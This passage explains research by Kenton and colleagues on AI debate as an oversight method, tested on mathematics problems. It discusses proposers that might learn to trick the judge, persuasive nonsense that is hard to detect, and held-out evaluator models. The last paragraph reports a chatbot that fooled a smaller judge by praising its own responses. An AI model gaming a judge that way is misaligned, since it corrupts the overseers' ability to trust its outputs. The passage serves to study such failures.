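Reference answers can shape a method even when they are never used as a reward. Kenton and colleagues settled on word limits after seeing accuracy collapse without them. If they had lacked reference answers, they could still have seen the critic winning nearly every debate, but less extreme results would have been harder to interpret. A lone proposer's rising reward could mean that its solutions are improving or that it is getting better at tricking the judge, and a judge that rejects more solutions could be accepting spurious critiques or noticing real errors.

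Testing debate on mathematics could make it look better or worse than it would in other subjects. An objection to a calculation is often easier to check than an objection to a value judgement, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive nonsense to be harder to detect where there is no objective answer. But their judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. Even after the critic found a real flaw, the judge might have to solve the problem itself, which would remove some of the advantage that debate has in theory.

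For tasks without ground-truth answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with a small judge and evaluating with a more powerful model that is held out of training. This would catch tricks that fool only the small judge, but it could miss tricks that fool both. One chatbot learned such a trick, praising its own responses, while training with a smaller judge.
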